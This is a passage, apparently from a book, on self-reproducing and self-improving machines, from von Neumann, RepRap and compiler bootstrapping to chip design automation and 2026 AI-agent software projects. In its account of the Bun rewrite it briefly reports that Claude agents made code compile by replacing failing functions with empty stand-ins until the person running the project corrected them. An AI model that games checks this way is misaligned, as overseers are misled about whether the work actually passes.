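Von Neumann argued from this construction that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only things simpler than itself, while a machine above that minimum can build others at least as complex as itself. He said that the process could then become "explosive", with each generation more capable than the last. I. J. Good described a similar process, the intelligence explosion, in 1965.

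Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds. But he admitted that he had no good estimate, that the number depends on what counts as a part, and that nobody had properly defined "complication". In a later manuscript he set out to prove that a machine could build any other machine of its class, including a copy of itself. He left partly open whether machines could progress from simple types to better ones, because he had no exact definition of "efficiency".

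Von Neumann's threshold concerns what a machine needs if its descendants are to evolve. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that he regarded mere copying as trivial, since crystals do it without growing more complex. Two later results support this distinction between copying and evolving. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made wooden blocks that, when shaken together on a tray, linked up into copies of an already linked pair. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, reports that Christopher Langton showed that a system can reproduce without being able to build anything else. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, includes the verdict that a universal constructor is "absurdly overkill" for replication alone.

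Evolution also requires that changes be inherited. To show how they could be, von Neumann added a fourth unit, *D*, which does some other job, and extended the description to cover it. A random fault in one of the machine's own parts may stop it working, but its offspring will not inherit the fault, because the constructor builds from the description. If the fault is in the description, the constructor builds the altered version and the copier duplicates the altered text, so any later generations inherit the change too. A change that affects *A*, *B* or *C* will usually make the offspring sterile, but if it affects only *D*, they can still reproduce and will make a different by-product.

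Von Neumann recognised that most such changes do harm or nothing. His machine can build something more complex than itself if it gets a suitable description, but it has no way of working out a better description. That requires a source of variations and a way of choosing among them. Mutation and selection supply these in nature, and engineers and their customers supplied them for machine tools. So although the threshold removes one reason for thinking that machines can't make better machines, it gives no reason to expect that they will.

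He also acknowledged that the model took a lot for granted. By assuming ready-made parts, he said, "one has thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He ignored fuel, too. Breakdowns posed a further difficulty, since engineers designed the computers of the time to stop at a single error so that someone could find it, while living things keep going by working around their faults. He reckoned that an organism that had to stop for every error would not run for a millisecond.

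### A factory that would grow on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara in California. The group considered four missions, including a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited the study's proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. A journal article on the study, also titled *Advanced automation for space missions*, lists the four missions.

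The plan was to land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, which would dig up soil, refine it and make parts to expand itself. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team chose this figure partly because NASA could plausibly deliver that much mass. An estimated 7 tons of the seed would be equipment for making microelectronics.

Freitas (1981), a participant, thought that von Neumann's theory and the automation of the day made such a factory feasible to design. He also discussed its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and information that a self-copying machine can supply. Von Neumann's machine had all its parts floating within reach. On the Moon, whatever the factory can't make has to arrive by rocket. If the factory supplies a share *c* of its own mass, then

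$$\text{mass sent from Earth} = (1-c)\times 100\ \text{tons}\times \text{number of copies}$$

Suppose that *c* is 95%. The first copy needs only 5 tons from Earth, but after ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, and the 1,023 copies have needed more than 5,000 tons. The shipments double along with the factories, so the supply from Earth eventually limits growth. A percentage by mass can also make a design look more self-sufficient than it is. Computer chips weigh almost nothing, but a factory that makes everything except its chips still can't make a working copy of itself.

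Information can come from outside as well. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes several options the team left open. The factory's computer could relay commands from workers on Earth, or it could handle routine jobs while people supervised. People could also live in the factory and help it replicate. Under the first two options, the factory could multiply while its designs and decisions still came from Earth, and people there could stop it by withholding them. Full closure would eliminate shipping costs, but it would also remove this way of stopping the factory. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), NASA's summary of the proposal, calls the factory remotely controlled and reprogrammable, so the team did not intend to leave it unsupervised.

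The team urged NASA to start at once with a small laboratory demonstration, operated by people at first and automated in stages, and hoped for a working factory on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. In *Self-replicating systems*, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, two engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, also proposed a 20-year development programme and discussed closure and the making of every kind of part as problems. Nobody has built the factory. A later paper, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, says that most of the advances still needed for a self-sustaining lunar industry are in robotics and additive manufacturing, usually called 3D printing.

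### RepRap: a printer that prints printer parts

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, took the opposite approach to closure by designing a self-copying machine that would depend on people. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), a paper he co-wrote, notes that researchers had usually tried to make such machines as independent as possible. Independence makes sense on the Moon, but Bowyer chose dependence because nearly every living species on Earth depends on others.

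Adrian Bowyer took the idea of a machine that reproduces with human help from Butler's clover, which needs bees to reproduce. The RepRap paper quotes Butler's passage. People are dexterous but can't make the same accurate part repeatedly. Machines can, but they are poor at assembly. RepRap would therefore make a kit of parts for a person to assemble. In return, its owner would get household goods, as the bee gets nectar. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* mentions door handles, sandals and coat hooks.

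RepRap melts a plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers to form a solid object. The team preferred this to computer-controlled milling because cutting metal takes large forces. A milling machine needs a massive base to withstand them, and to copy itself it would have to make that base too. Printing takes very little force, and the software only has to slice a computer model of the part into flat layers and fill in each one. The team also ruled out any printing process that used a laser, because a printer was unlikely ever to be able to print one.

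In 2008 a prototype copied most of its printed parts, and Vik Olliver, a team member in Auckland, assembled them into a second machine. The RepRap project later said the machine could make 70% of its own parts. The owner had to buy the rest, including the motors, steel rods and electronics. In *RepRap*, Sells, Smith and colleagues describe the bought parts as standard components available worldwide. The project hoped to raise the figure by printing electrical circuits, though not the chips. Here too a single percentage is a poor guide to independence, because a plastic bracket and a motor each count as one part. RepRap is an "assisted" replicator by the definitions in Jones and colleagues. As of 2011, nobody had built an artificial machine that could copy itself from raw materials without help.

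RepRap has all the parts of von Neumann's scheme, divided among files, a printer and its owner. The description is a set of files on the internet, which any computer can copy. The printer and its owner's hands together are the constructor, and the owner is also the controller. A chipped bracket on the parent machine does not reappear in the copy, because the printer works from the files and not from its own brackets. This is an advantage over Maudslay's method of cutting one screw from another. Someone still has to make sure that the parent prints accurately enough for the new parts to fit.

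Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps after two and a half years. If all of them had descended from a single printer, their number would have doubled roughly every eleven weeks. But the count doesn't show how the machines were made. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) is by an enthusiast who helped to buy one of the first few RepRaps in the United States, which came with pieces cut from acrylic sheet. He admired the project but thought that replication, the idea in its name, was a mistake. He wrote that hardly any owners printed printers for other people, and that a mass-produced descendant of RepRap cost much less than one he could make himself. This is one person's impression, but the price difference would explain why so few owners did it, since people had little reason to spend days printing and assembling something a factory sold for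 less.

RepRap's design spread much further than its self-copying did, and the improvements were also in the design. Copying a printer from the same files increases the number of printers without improving them, unlike the feedback loop in which a better lathe helps people make a still better one. Bowyer's team expected people to make the improvements, with RepRap evolving through its owners' choices as the Labrador evolved from the wolf. The team published everything needed to build the machine, under a licence that required anyone who improved it to share the improvement on similar terms.

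In the 2011 paper this was still a hope, but some users did it. One of them, Josef Prusa, redesigned the second RepRap model, the Mendel, to make it simpler to build. The Hackaday writer spent a weekend building a Prusa Mendel with Prusa, who had printed the parts, and Kliment Yanev, who wrote a popular program for controlling the printers. Prusa proposed the changes, and other owners approved them by downloading his files and building his version. The printers only made the parts specified in the files, so a Prusa Mendel loaded with the old files would have printed parts for the old machine.

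## Compilers and other programs that write programs

A RepRap printer makes whatever its files describe, and people write the files. A computer also follows a file, a program made up of a long list of simple machine code instructions such as "add these two numbers" or "go back to step 12". Since a program is a list, another program can write it. A compiler does this by translating text that people find easier to write. In the early 1950s, few programmers believed that a machine could write machine code as well as they could.

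### From A-0 to FORTRAN

In the early 1950s, programmers kept libraries of subroutines, short stretches of code for common jobs such as finding a square root. To reuse one, a programmer copied it into the new program by hand and adjusted its memory addresses, which was tedious and easy to get wrong. In 1952 Grace Hopper, a mathematician at Remington Rand, got a computer to do this with a system called A-0. The programmer listed the code numbers of the subroutines and the data they should work on, and A-0 fetched the subroutines from a tape and joined them into one program. Hopper called it a compiler because it gathered the subroutines into one place. People had written all the subroutines, so A-0 did little beyond the clerical part of programming.

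People called this "automatic programming", but they used the term loosely. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that to many programmers it meant only writing short names instead of numbers for instructions and addresses, and to others, fetching subroutines from a library. He says A-2, a successor to A-0 that Knuth and Trabb Pardo date to 1953, was still largely a "subroutine-fixer" in early 1954.

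Programmers had good reasons to doubt that such systems could replace them. The early systems made computers run five or ten times slower, and some promoters claimed that the systems had an almost human understanding of what the user needed. Pride also contributed to the programmers' doubts. *Programming in America in the 1950s* (Backus, 1976) describes them as a "priesthood" who thought that writing an efficient program took a kind of invention no mechanical process could manage. They welcomed help with drudgery but scorned anything that would let outsiders program. Backus's own project met with this scorn, and he admits that his impressions are biased.

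IBM's 704 computer, announced in 1954, made the problem harder. Earlier machines had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, so programs spent most of their time in slow subroutines and nobody noticed a little waste elsewhere. The 704 did this arithmetic ten times faster, which would make any waste noticeable. Backus feared that programmers would reject FORTRAN if its code ran only half as fast as code they wrote by hand. His team therefore treated the language as the easy part and put most of its effort into the compiler. For more than two years, the team kept expecting to finish in about six months.

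A FORTRAN program looks much like algebra. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, begin with this formula:

$$\text{root} = \frac{-(B/2)+\sqrt{(B/2)^2-AC}}{A}$$

The programmer typed the formula for a root of a quadratic equation as a single statement, `ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`, and the compiler worked out how to calculate it. Its instructions calculated *B*/2 only once, although the term appears twice, and squared the result by multiplying it by itself, which was quicker than using the general routine for powers.

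The compiler had more to work out when a program used tables of numbers. The 704 stored a table as one long line, column after column. The simple way to find an entry is to multiply the column number by the length of a column and then add the row number. A good programmer working along a row of a 20-row table would skip the multiplication and move 20 places from the previous entry. The compiler had to detect when this shortcut was safe. The first compiled code often astonished the team with changes they wouldn't have thought of making themselves, but whoever had written the part of the compiler that made a change could still explain it.

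### What the first users measured

IBM sent the compiler to its customers in April 1957. Backus and colleagues describe a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The 704 turned the statements into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but he traced the error to one of his own statements and corrected it. He estimated that writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days, plus time to find the mistakes, and would not have made the program appreciably faster. Backus and colleagues acknowledge that one case chosen by a system's makers is seldom good evidence.

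Figures from a customer are more convincing. George Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, reports measurements at General Motors' research laboratories, where FORTRAN cut programming effort by a factor of 5 to 10. That figure excludes the time spent working out how to solve the problem. When he included computer time and debugging, the search for mistakes, the cost of a typical job fell by a factor of 2.5. By Amdahl's formula, the two figures are consistent if the work that FORTRAN sped up had been between two-thirds and three-quarters of the original cost. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, put the saving on programming and debugging at about 4 to 1. He thought that FORTRAN was producing over half the new instructions at about sixty sites.

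Backus and Heising (1964) reported in *FORTRAN* that compiled programs compared well with handwritten ones as long as people wrote their loops in the form that the compiler could analyse. In return, users had to accept slow compiling, with about a minute needed for a program consisting of the single word STOP. The evidence on speed comes mostly from the team and its customers, but the customers paid for the machine time, so they had reason to care, and they could check the compiled instructions themselves. Ryckman remembered that it was great sport to read them and "either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity".

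In 1954 Backus's team predicted that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", but it eliminated neither. At General Motors, people began to write larger and more complex programs, which soon made direct comparisons with the old method impossible. Engineers and scientists learned to program for themselves, and Ryckman estimated that the computer workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have without FORTRAN.

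Programmers spent less time choosing machine instructions and more on formulas, loops and the overall plan of a program. The job title "coder" also gave way to "programmer", but this is poor evidence that the work had changed, since Backus said in the *Transcript of Question and Answer Session* that janitors had become "custodians" for the same reason.

### How a compiler compiles itself

A compiler is a program, so a compiler can translate it. It can even translate its own text. Corrado Böhm was the first to describe a compiler in its own language, in 1954, according to Backus. This seems circular, but bootstrapping works here as it did for Maudslay's lead screws, and the programmer starts from a cruder compiler. For a new language, the steps are as follows:

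1. The programmer writes a small compiler, *C*₀, by hand in machine code. It handles only a simple part of the language.
2. Using only that part, she writes the text of a full compiler, *S*. *C*₀ translates *S* into a working compiler, *C*₁, which handles the whole language but runs slowly, because *C*₀ produces clumsy code.
3. *C*₁ translates *S* again. The resulting compiler, *C*₂, does the same job as *C*₁ but runs faster, because *C*₁ uses the better methods set out in *S*.
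4. *C*₂ translates *S* once more, as a check.

$$C_0(S)=C_1,\qquad C_1(S)=C_2,\qquad C_2(S)=C_2$$

The last step should reproduce *C*₂ bit for bit. *C*₁ and *C*₂ differ internally, but both follow the rules in *S*, so they should translate any text in the same way. If the result differs from *C*₂, something has gone wrong. If it matches, the programmer can throw *C*₀ away.

Timothy Hart and Michael Levin did much the same at MIT in 1962 with a compiler for Lisp, a language popular in early AI research. They used an existing interpreter in place of *C*₀. An interpreter is a program that carries out statements one by one without first translating the whole text. They wrote their compiler in Lisp, ran it on the interpreter and had it translate its own text. This produced a compiler in machine code that could run without the interpreter.

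The feedback loop speeds up the compiler only once, because translating *S* with *C*₂ produces *C*₂ again. To get a better compiler, someone has to improve *S*, which the old compiler then translates.

### Checking a compiler that other compilers made

After a few rounds of this, the compiler in use is several generations away from any machine code written by hand. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, concluded in a 1984 lecture that reading a program's source text does not show that the compiled tool is sound. The match in step 4 doesn't show it either, because a compiler and its copy can match while both are wrong, as two of Maudslay's plates could.

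David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, used a second compiler to check the first, much as the third plate is used to check the other two. He published his method, diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. To check a compiler that was made by compiling its own source code, *S*, a programmer first compiles *S* with another compiler for the same language that has a different origin. This produces a new compiler whose machine code is very different from that of the compiler being checked, but which should behave in the same way. The programmer then uses the new compiler to compile *S* again. The result should be identical to the compiler being checked.

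Wheeler demonstrated this on four compilers, including GCC, a large and widely used compiler for the language C. The second compiler can be slow and old-fashioned, provided that it translates *S* correctly and doesn't share a hidden fault with the first. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source text, but someone still has to read the text to judge whether it is good.

Wheeler's method works only if compiling the same text always gives the same result. Often it doesn't, because the tools add the date and time, the name of a folder or a list of files in no fixed order. Since the 2010s, volunteers at Debian, which publishes a version of the Linux operating system, and at other projects have been removing these differences. With the result, called a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and check that it gives exactly the program they downloaded. But if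 everyone uses the same faulty compiler, they will get the same faulty program, so reproducible builds don't replace Wheeler's method.

A compiler can match its source exactly and still translate badly. To rule this out, Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French research institute Inria wrote CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. If a C program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert translates it, the proof guarantees that the translation does only what the original allows. Testing covers one program at a time, whereas the proof covers every program that CompCert will ever compile. (Chip makers use proofs for a similar reason.)

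Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers for a 2011 paper, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, wrote random C programs, avoiding any whose meaning the C standard leaves undefined. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the answers differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without reporting an error.

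CompCert had bugs too, but the team found mistranslations only in parts that the proof did not cover, such as the early stage that reads the C text. After Leroy's group fixed these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more. Csmith also exposed a gap in the processor description that the proof relied on. The description left out a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number that was too large, which the next tool in the chain rejected. These results strongly support the proof and show where people still need to test.

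### Two programs written by AI agents in 2026

Leroy could write a proof that covers all of CompCert's translations because CompCert follows fixed rules that he could write down. AI agents can work from a much vaguer request, but nobody has a comparable proof about what they will write, so people have to check each program separately. In two projects from 2026, people checked the programs with tests and older tools.

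In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had set 16 agents to write a C compiler from scratch. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code in Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

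Carlini chose the goal and some of the design, and each agent decided what to work on next. He spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback for the agents. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added a system that automatically tested each change.

Linux caused a different problem because it was one enormous job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. To solve this, Carlini had GCC, the compiler that Wheeler had also checked, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. If Linux ran, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the agents could narrow down the fault by giving more of the files back to GCC. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

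The new compiler can't yet replace GCC. It still uses GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own version is over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, are still buggy. The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded.

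FORTRAN had almost the opposite strengths. Backus's team spent 18 person-years on a compiler of about 25,000 instructions, and it produced code that could compete with an expert's. The team also had to invent many of its methods, whereas Carlini's agents were writing a kind of program that had existed for decades. The agents had no internet access, but Claude's training very probably included the source code of other compilers. Simon Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the agents' code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that automating implementation makes design and stewardship more important.

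The second project translated Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of crashes and memory leaks. Many of them happened because the program used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. Rust's compiler rejects the first two mistakes in ordinary code, and Rust programs normally release memory automatically. After a rewrite, the compiler would therefore do part of the checking. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought rewriting it would take three engineers about a year.

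Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that Claude agents completed the rewrite in 11 days, with up to 64 working at once, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used a model the company had not yet released. His estimate of the human effort is plausible, though. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that a rewrite estimated at nine months can take two years or more, because people keep adding features to the original.

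Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He wanted the new code to follow the old code file by file so his team could still maintain it. For each piece, one agent wrote the Rust and at least two others reviewed it. Sumner showed the reviewers only the changes and told them to assume the code was wrong. Rust's compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. At one point the agents got code to compile by replacing the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed their instructions, as he usually did when they made mistakes.

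The main check was Bun's existing test suite. His team had written it in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux, the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test. Once the suite passed on six platforms, he confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and approved the change. He had read a lot of the code, but the change added more than a million lines, so he also relied on checking that the AI reviewers were catching mistakes.

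Anthropic began using the Rust version of Bun in its programming tool, Claude Code, in June 2026. Willison (2026) found it in his copy in July, when Bun's developers had publicly released it only as a preview. Sumner reports that the Rust version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known new ones, which his team then repaired. One of the new bugs came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the line checked a result and updated a list. Rust's compiler removes that kind of check from the version users receive, so it removed the update too. The version developers use for testing kept the line and worked correctly.

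## Computer chips designed with computers

Sumner's team could fix the new bugs in Bun by releasing another version. Chip makers seldom have that option, because most of a chip's logic is a fixed pattern of silicon and metal, and correcting it means manufacturing new chips. A single attempt can cost tens of millions of dollars, as Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) point out in *Design Conductor*, and verification often takes more than half of a chip's budget. Since the 1970s, engineers have used electronic design automation, software that runs on earlier chips, to do much of this verification and more and more of the design.

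### Why engineers stopped drawing chips by hand

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and layers of metal wire that connect them. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. People drew the layout by hand at hundreds of times its actual size and cut the shapes out of red plastic film for the factory to photograph and shrink. The Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million transistors, and drawing them by hand at the same rate would have taken over 1,300 times as long.

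Engineers first used software to check circuits. They had been testing a circuit by building it from separate components, but components inside a chip behave differently, and nobody can rewire them. In 1973 Laurence Nagel and his supervisor Donald Pederson, at the University of California, Berkeley, released SPICE, a program that predicts the voltages in a circuit from a list of its components. For each junction, SPICE writes an equation setting the current flowing in equal to the current flowing out. It solves these equations together, then solves them again for each small step forward in time. This is too slow for millions of transistors at once, so engineers reserve it for small circuits where the exact voltages matter.

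Laying out a chip also took inside knowledge, because each factory had its own long list of rules about how narrow wires could be and how close together. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox replaced these with a short set of rules in their 1980 textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*. They expressed every distance as a multiple of one length, λ, about half the width of the narrowest line the factory could make. A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ from the next one. When the factory learned to make finer lines, λ shrank and the same drawing still worked. The rules wasted some space, but students could now design a chip without knowing how the factory worked, and a program could check their drawings.

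Designers still chose the logic gates, which are small groups of transistors that combine signals. In the 1980s they began to describe a circuit's behaviour in a hardware description language, which looks like a programming language except that everything in it happens at once. Logic synthesis programs translated the description into gates, much as FORTRAN compilers translated programs into machine instructions. Engineers from General Electric founded Synopsys, one of the companies that made logic synthesis programs, in 1986.

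Somebody then had to decide where each gate went (placement) and draw the wires between them (routing). In 1983 three IBM researchers, Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi, published a method for placement called simulated annealing. The program starts with any arrangement and makes a small random change, such as swapping two gates. If the change shortens the wiring, the program keeps it. If it lengthens the wiring by an amount *d*, the program keeps it with probability

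$$e^{-d/T}$$

where *T* is a number that the program gradually lowers. Early on, it accepts many bad swaps, which lets it escape from arrangements that no single swap would improve. Later it accepts almost none. Annealing was also one of the baselines in the dispute over Google's AlphaChip forty years later.

### One small function, from description to layout

Suppose a heater has three temperature sensors, and a chip must switch it off when at least two of them report that it is too hot. An engineer can write this in one line of Verilog, a common hardware description language:

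`assign off = (a & b) | (b & c) | (a & c);`

The symbol `&` means "and", and `|` means "or". Taken literally, the line calls for three AND gates and two OR gates, each with two inputs. The synthesis program looks for a cheaper version using the algebra of logic, in which a product stands for "and" and a sum for "or":

$$ab+bc+ac \;=\; ab+c(a+b)$$

The right-hand side needs only four gates. The program picks them from a library, a catalogue of ready-made gates for a particular factory's process. Many gates come in several sizes, and the larger ones are faster on long wires but take more space and power. The engineer sets a time limit, say 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the program looks for the smallest gates that meet it.

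Next, the placement program puts the four gates in rows, close to each other and to the wires from the sensors, and the router connects them through several layers of metal. Long wires delay signals, so another program recalculates the timing from the actual layout. If the answer takes too long, say 230 picoseconds, the software tries bigger gates or other positions. If nothing works, the engineer has to relax the deadline or rewrite the description. After a last check against the factory's rules, the engineer sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

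Software chose the gates and drew the wires after people had chosen the factory, the deadline and the rule that the heater switches off when two of the three sensors report a problem. If two sensors fail and keep reporting no problem, the heater will never switch off, even though the chip follows that rule correctly.

### How engineers check what they can't read

Nobody can check a layout of millions of gates by reading it. The oldest alternative is simulation, in which a program works out what the circuit would do with given inputs. The heater circuit has only eight input combinations, so an engineer can try them all. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2<sup>128</sup> combinations. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years, so engineers can simulate only a sample of them.

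Equivalence checking avoids this by comparing two versions of the same circuit, such as the engineer's description and the gates that came out of synthesis. The program searches for an input that would make them disagree. For the heater, it asks whether any *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

$$(ab+bc+ac)\;\oplus\;\big(ab+c(a+b)\big)=1$$

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two sides is true. None do, so the versions are equivalent. On larger circuits the program rules out huge groups of inputs at once by reasoning about the formulas, and it splits a chip into pieces by matching up the memory elements in the two versions. Like Wheeler's double compiling, this checks a product against its source and can't find a mistake in the source. For that, engineers can use a formal proof, which compares the circuit with a mathematical statement of what it should do. A divider, for instance, must always give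 a quotient and remainder that lead back to the original number.

These methods existed by the early 1990s, but chip makers still relied mainly on simulation. Intel's Pentium divided by looking up each digit of the answer in a table, and five entries that should have held the number 2 held 0. Few divisions reached those entries, so Intel's tests missed them. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, traced errors in his work on prime numbers to the chip. In the best-known example, the Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

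Intel estimated that an ordinary user would encounter the fault once in 27,000 years, and at first it replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. IBM disputed the estimate and stopped shipping its Pentium computers. In December 1994 Intel gave in and offered everyone a replacement, which cost the company $475 million.

After that, proof seemed worth the expense. In 1995 Intel's rival AMD obtained a computer-checked proof, like CompCert's, that the division method of its K5 processor was correct. Intel built up its own team, and in 2009 its engineers reported that proof had largely replaced simulation for the part of the Core i7 processor that does arithmetic. An equivalence check would have caught the Pentium's fault only if the table had been right in the original description, but a proof about division itself would have caught it either way.

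### What was left for the designer

By the early 2000s, engineers at companies such as Intel and AMD were using tools that generated complete layouts for sections of a chip, such as a cache (a small, fast memory) or a USB port. According to *Autonomous Tools and Design*, an article in a computing journal, the designer sets the parameters, the tool searches for a layout, and the designer studies the result and changes the parameters for the next run. Designers call these runs "experiments". The article divides their new work into framing the problem for the tool, evaluating the results, and adjusting the settings or the tool itself.

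The article reports that software engineers were displacing electrical engineers with deep knowledge of chip physics in this work, much as programmers took over planning from machinists under numerical control. Some control also passed to the people who write the tools, because their assumptions determine which layouts a search will find. Tool developers at the chip makers watched how designers changed the parameters, then rewrote the code to suit. The article warns that as people move on to other projects, neither the programmers nor the designers may fully understand what a tool will do. It gives examples but no measurements, so it can't show how common that is.

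### A loop that ran for decades

For half a century, engineers have designed each generation of chips with software running on the previous one, making chip design the longest-running feedback loop in computing. In 2010, the software engineer and writer Ramez Naam used this example to argue against the idea that self-improving machines must outpace us. Magnus Vinding quotes him at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam wrote that Intel was already a superhuman intelligence made up of people and computers. Its faster chips allowed better simulations and design software, which helped it make faster chips. Yet Intel's growth had slowed, as it does at most large companies, because other forces held it back.

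He cites a slowdown in the size of companies, which is a poor measure of how fast chips improved. The number of transistors that fit on a chip kept doubling about every two years for four decades. But the doubling didn't speed up, which supports his argument.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured what it took to keep up this pace in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated progress as a product:

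$$\text{growth rate of chip density}=\text{research productivity}\times\text{research effort}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density grew steadily by about 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. By 2014, each doubling of density therefore took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s, even though researchers had vastly better computers. Without those computers, effort might have had to rise faster still, but the figures don't show by how much. Density also depends mostly on manufacturing finer lines, and better design software helps with that only to a limited extent.

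People still did the research throughout, and a faster chip didn't make them think faster. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), two years before Naam's essay. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the next doubling might take nineteen months instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such machines, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would pay to link many of them together. Neither had figures from Intel. Yudkowsky then imagined engineers who were themselves software running on the chips they designed, so that doubling the speed of the chips would also double the speed of the research. Intel's history is good evidence that people can use chips to design better chips for decades without runaway acceleration, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen without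 people in the loop.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

People in the loop often still placed the macros, large ready-made blocks such as memories, by hand. The positions of these blocks affect a chip's speed, power and cost (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*). In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in Nature in 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google claimed that their automated method did in under six hours what took engineers months, and that its layouts were as good as or better than the engineers' layouts on all the main measures.

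Google later named the method AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The program puts macros on a grid one at a time, a conventional method then fills in the small gates, and the program gets a score for the whole arrangement. A lower cost means a better score:

$$\text{cost}=\text{wire length}+w_1\times\text{density}+w_2\times\text{congestion}$$

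The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much crowded gates and crowded wiring affect the result. This result is a quick stand-in for the speed and power of the finished chip, which take much longer to work out. The program can also be trained on other chips first. The Google team calls this pre-training and regards it as the method's main advantage.

Other specialists had trouble reproducing the results. In 2022 a second group at Google claimed that well-implemented simulated annealing did better. In 2023 Cheng and Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and also found that annealing did better. According to Data Center Dynamics, in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, the expert who had praised the work in a Nature commentary retracted his article. Igor Markov, a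 member of the second Google group, also published a critique. He told Communications of the ACM that AlphaChip was slower than annealing and no better, and that it was much slower than commercial tools. He also accused its developers of selective reporting and other questionable practices, which they deny.

Nature opened an investigation in 2023. A year later it published an addendum by the paper's authors and removed its warning to readers. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum and the release of a program already trained on other chips. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied to the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They quote Nature as concluding that "there is little that actually needs correcting". They also complain that Cheng's group skipped pre-training, ran 26 programs to collect experience where Google ran 512, stopped training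 too soon, and tested on older types of chip.

In a revision dated November 2025, Cheng and colleagues tried to meet these objections. They started from Google's pre-trained program, raised the 26 to 256, doubled the recommended length of training and added more modern test chips. Annealing and human experts still did better, with far less computing. They point out that Google once stated in its own instructions that training from scratch gave results as good as or better than those in the paper. They also say that some of the original data and code remain unavailable, and that they could not confirm the claims about pre-training and large designs.

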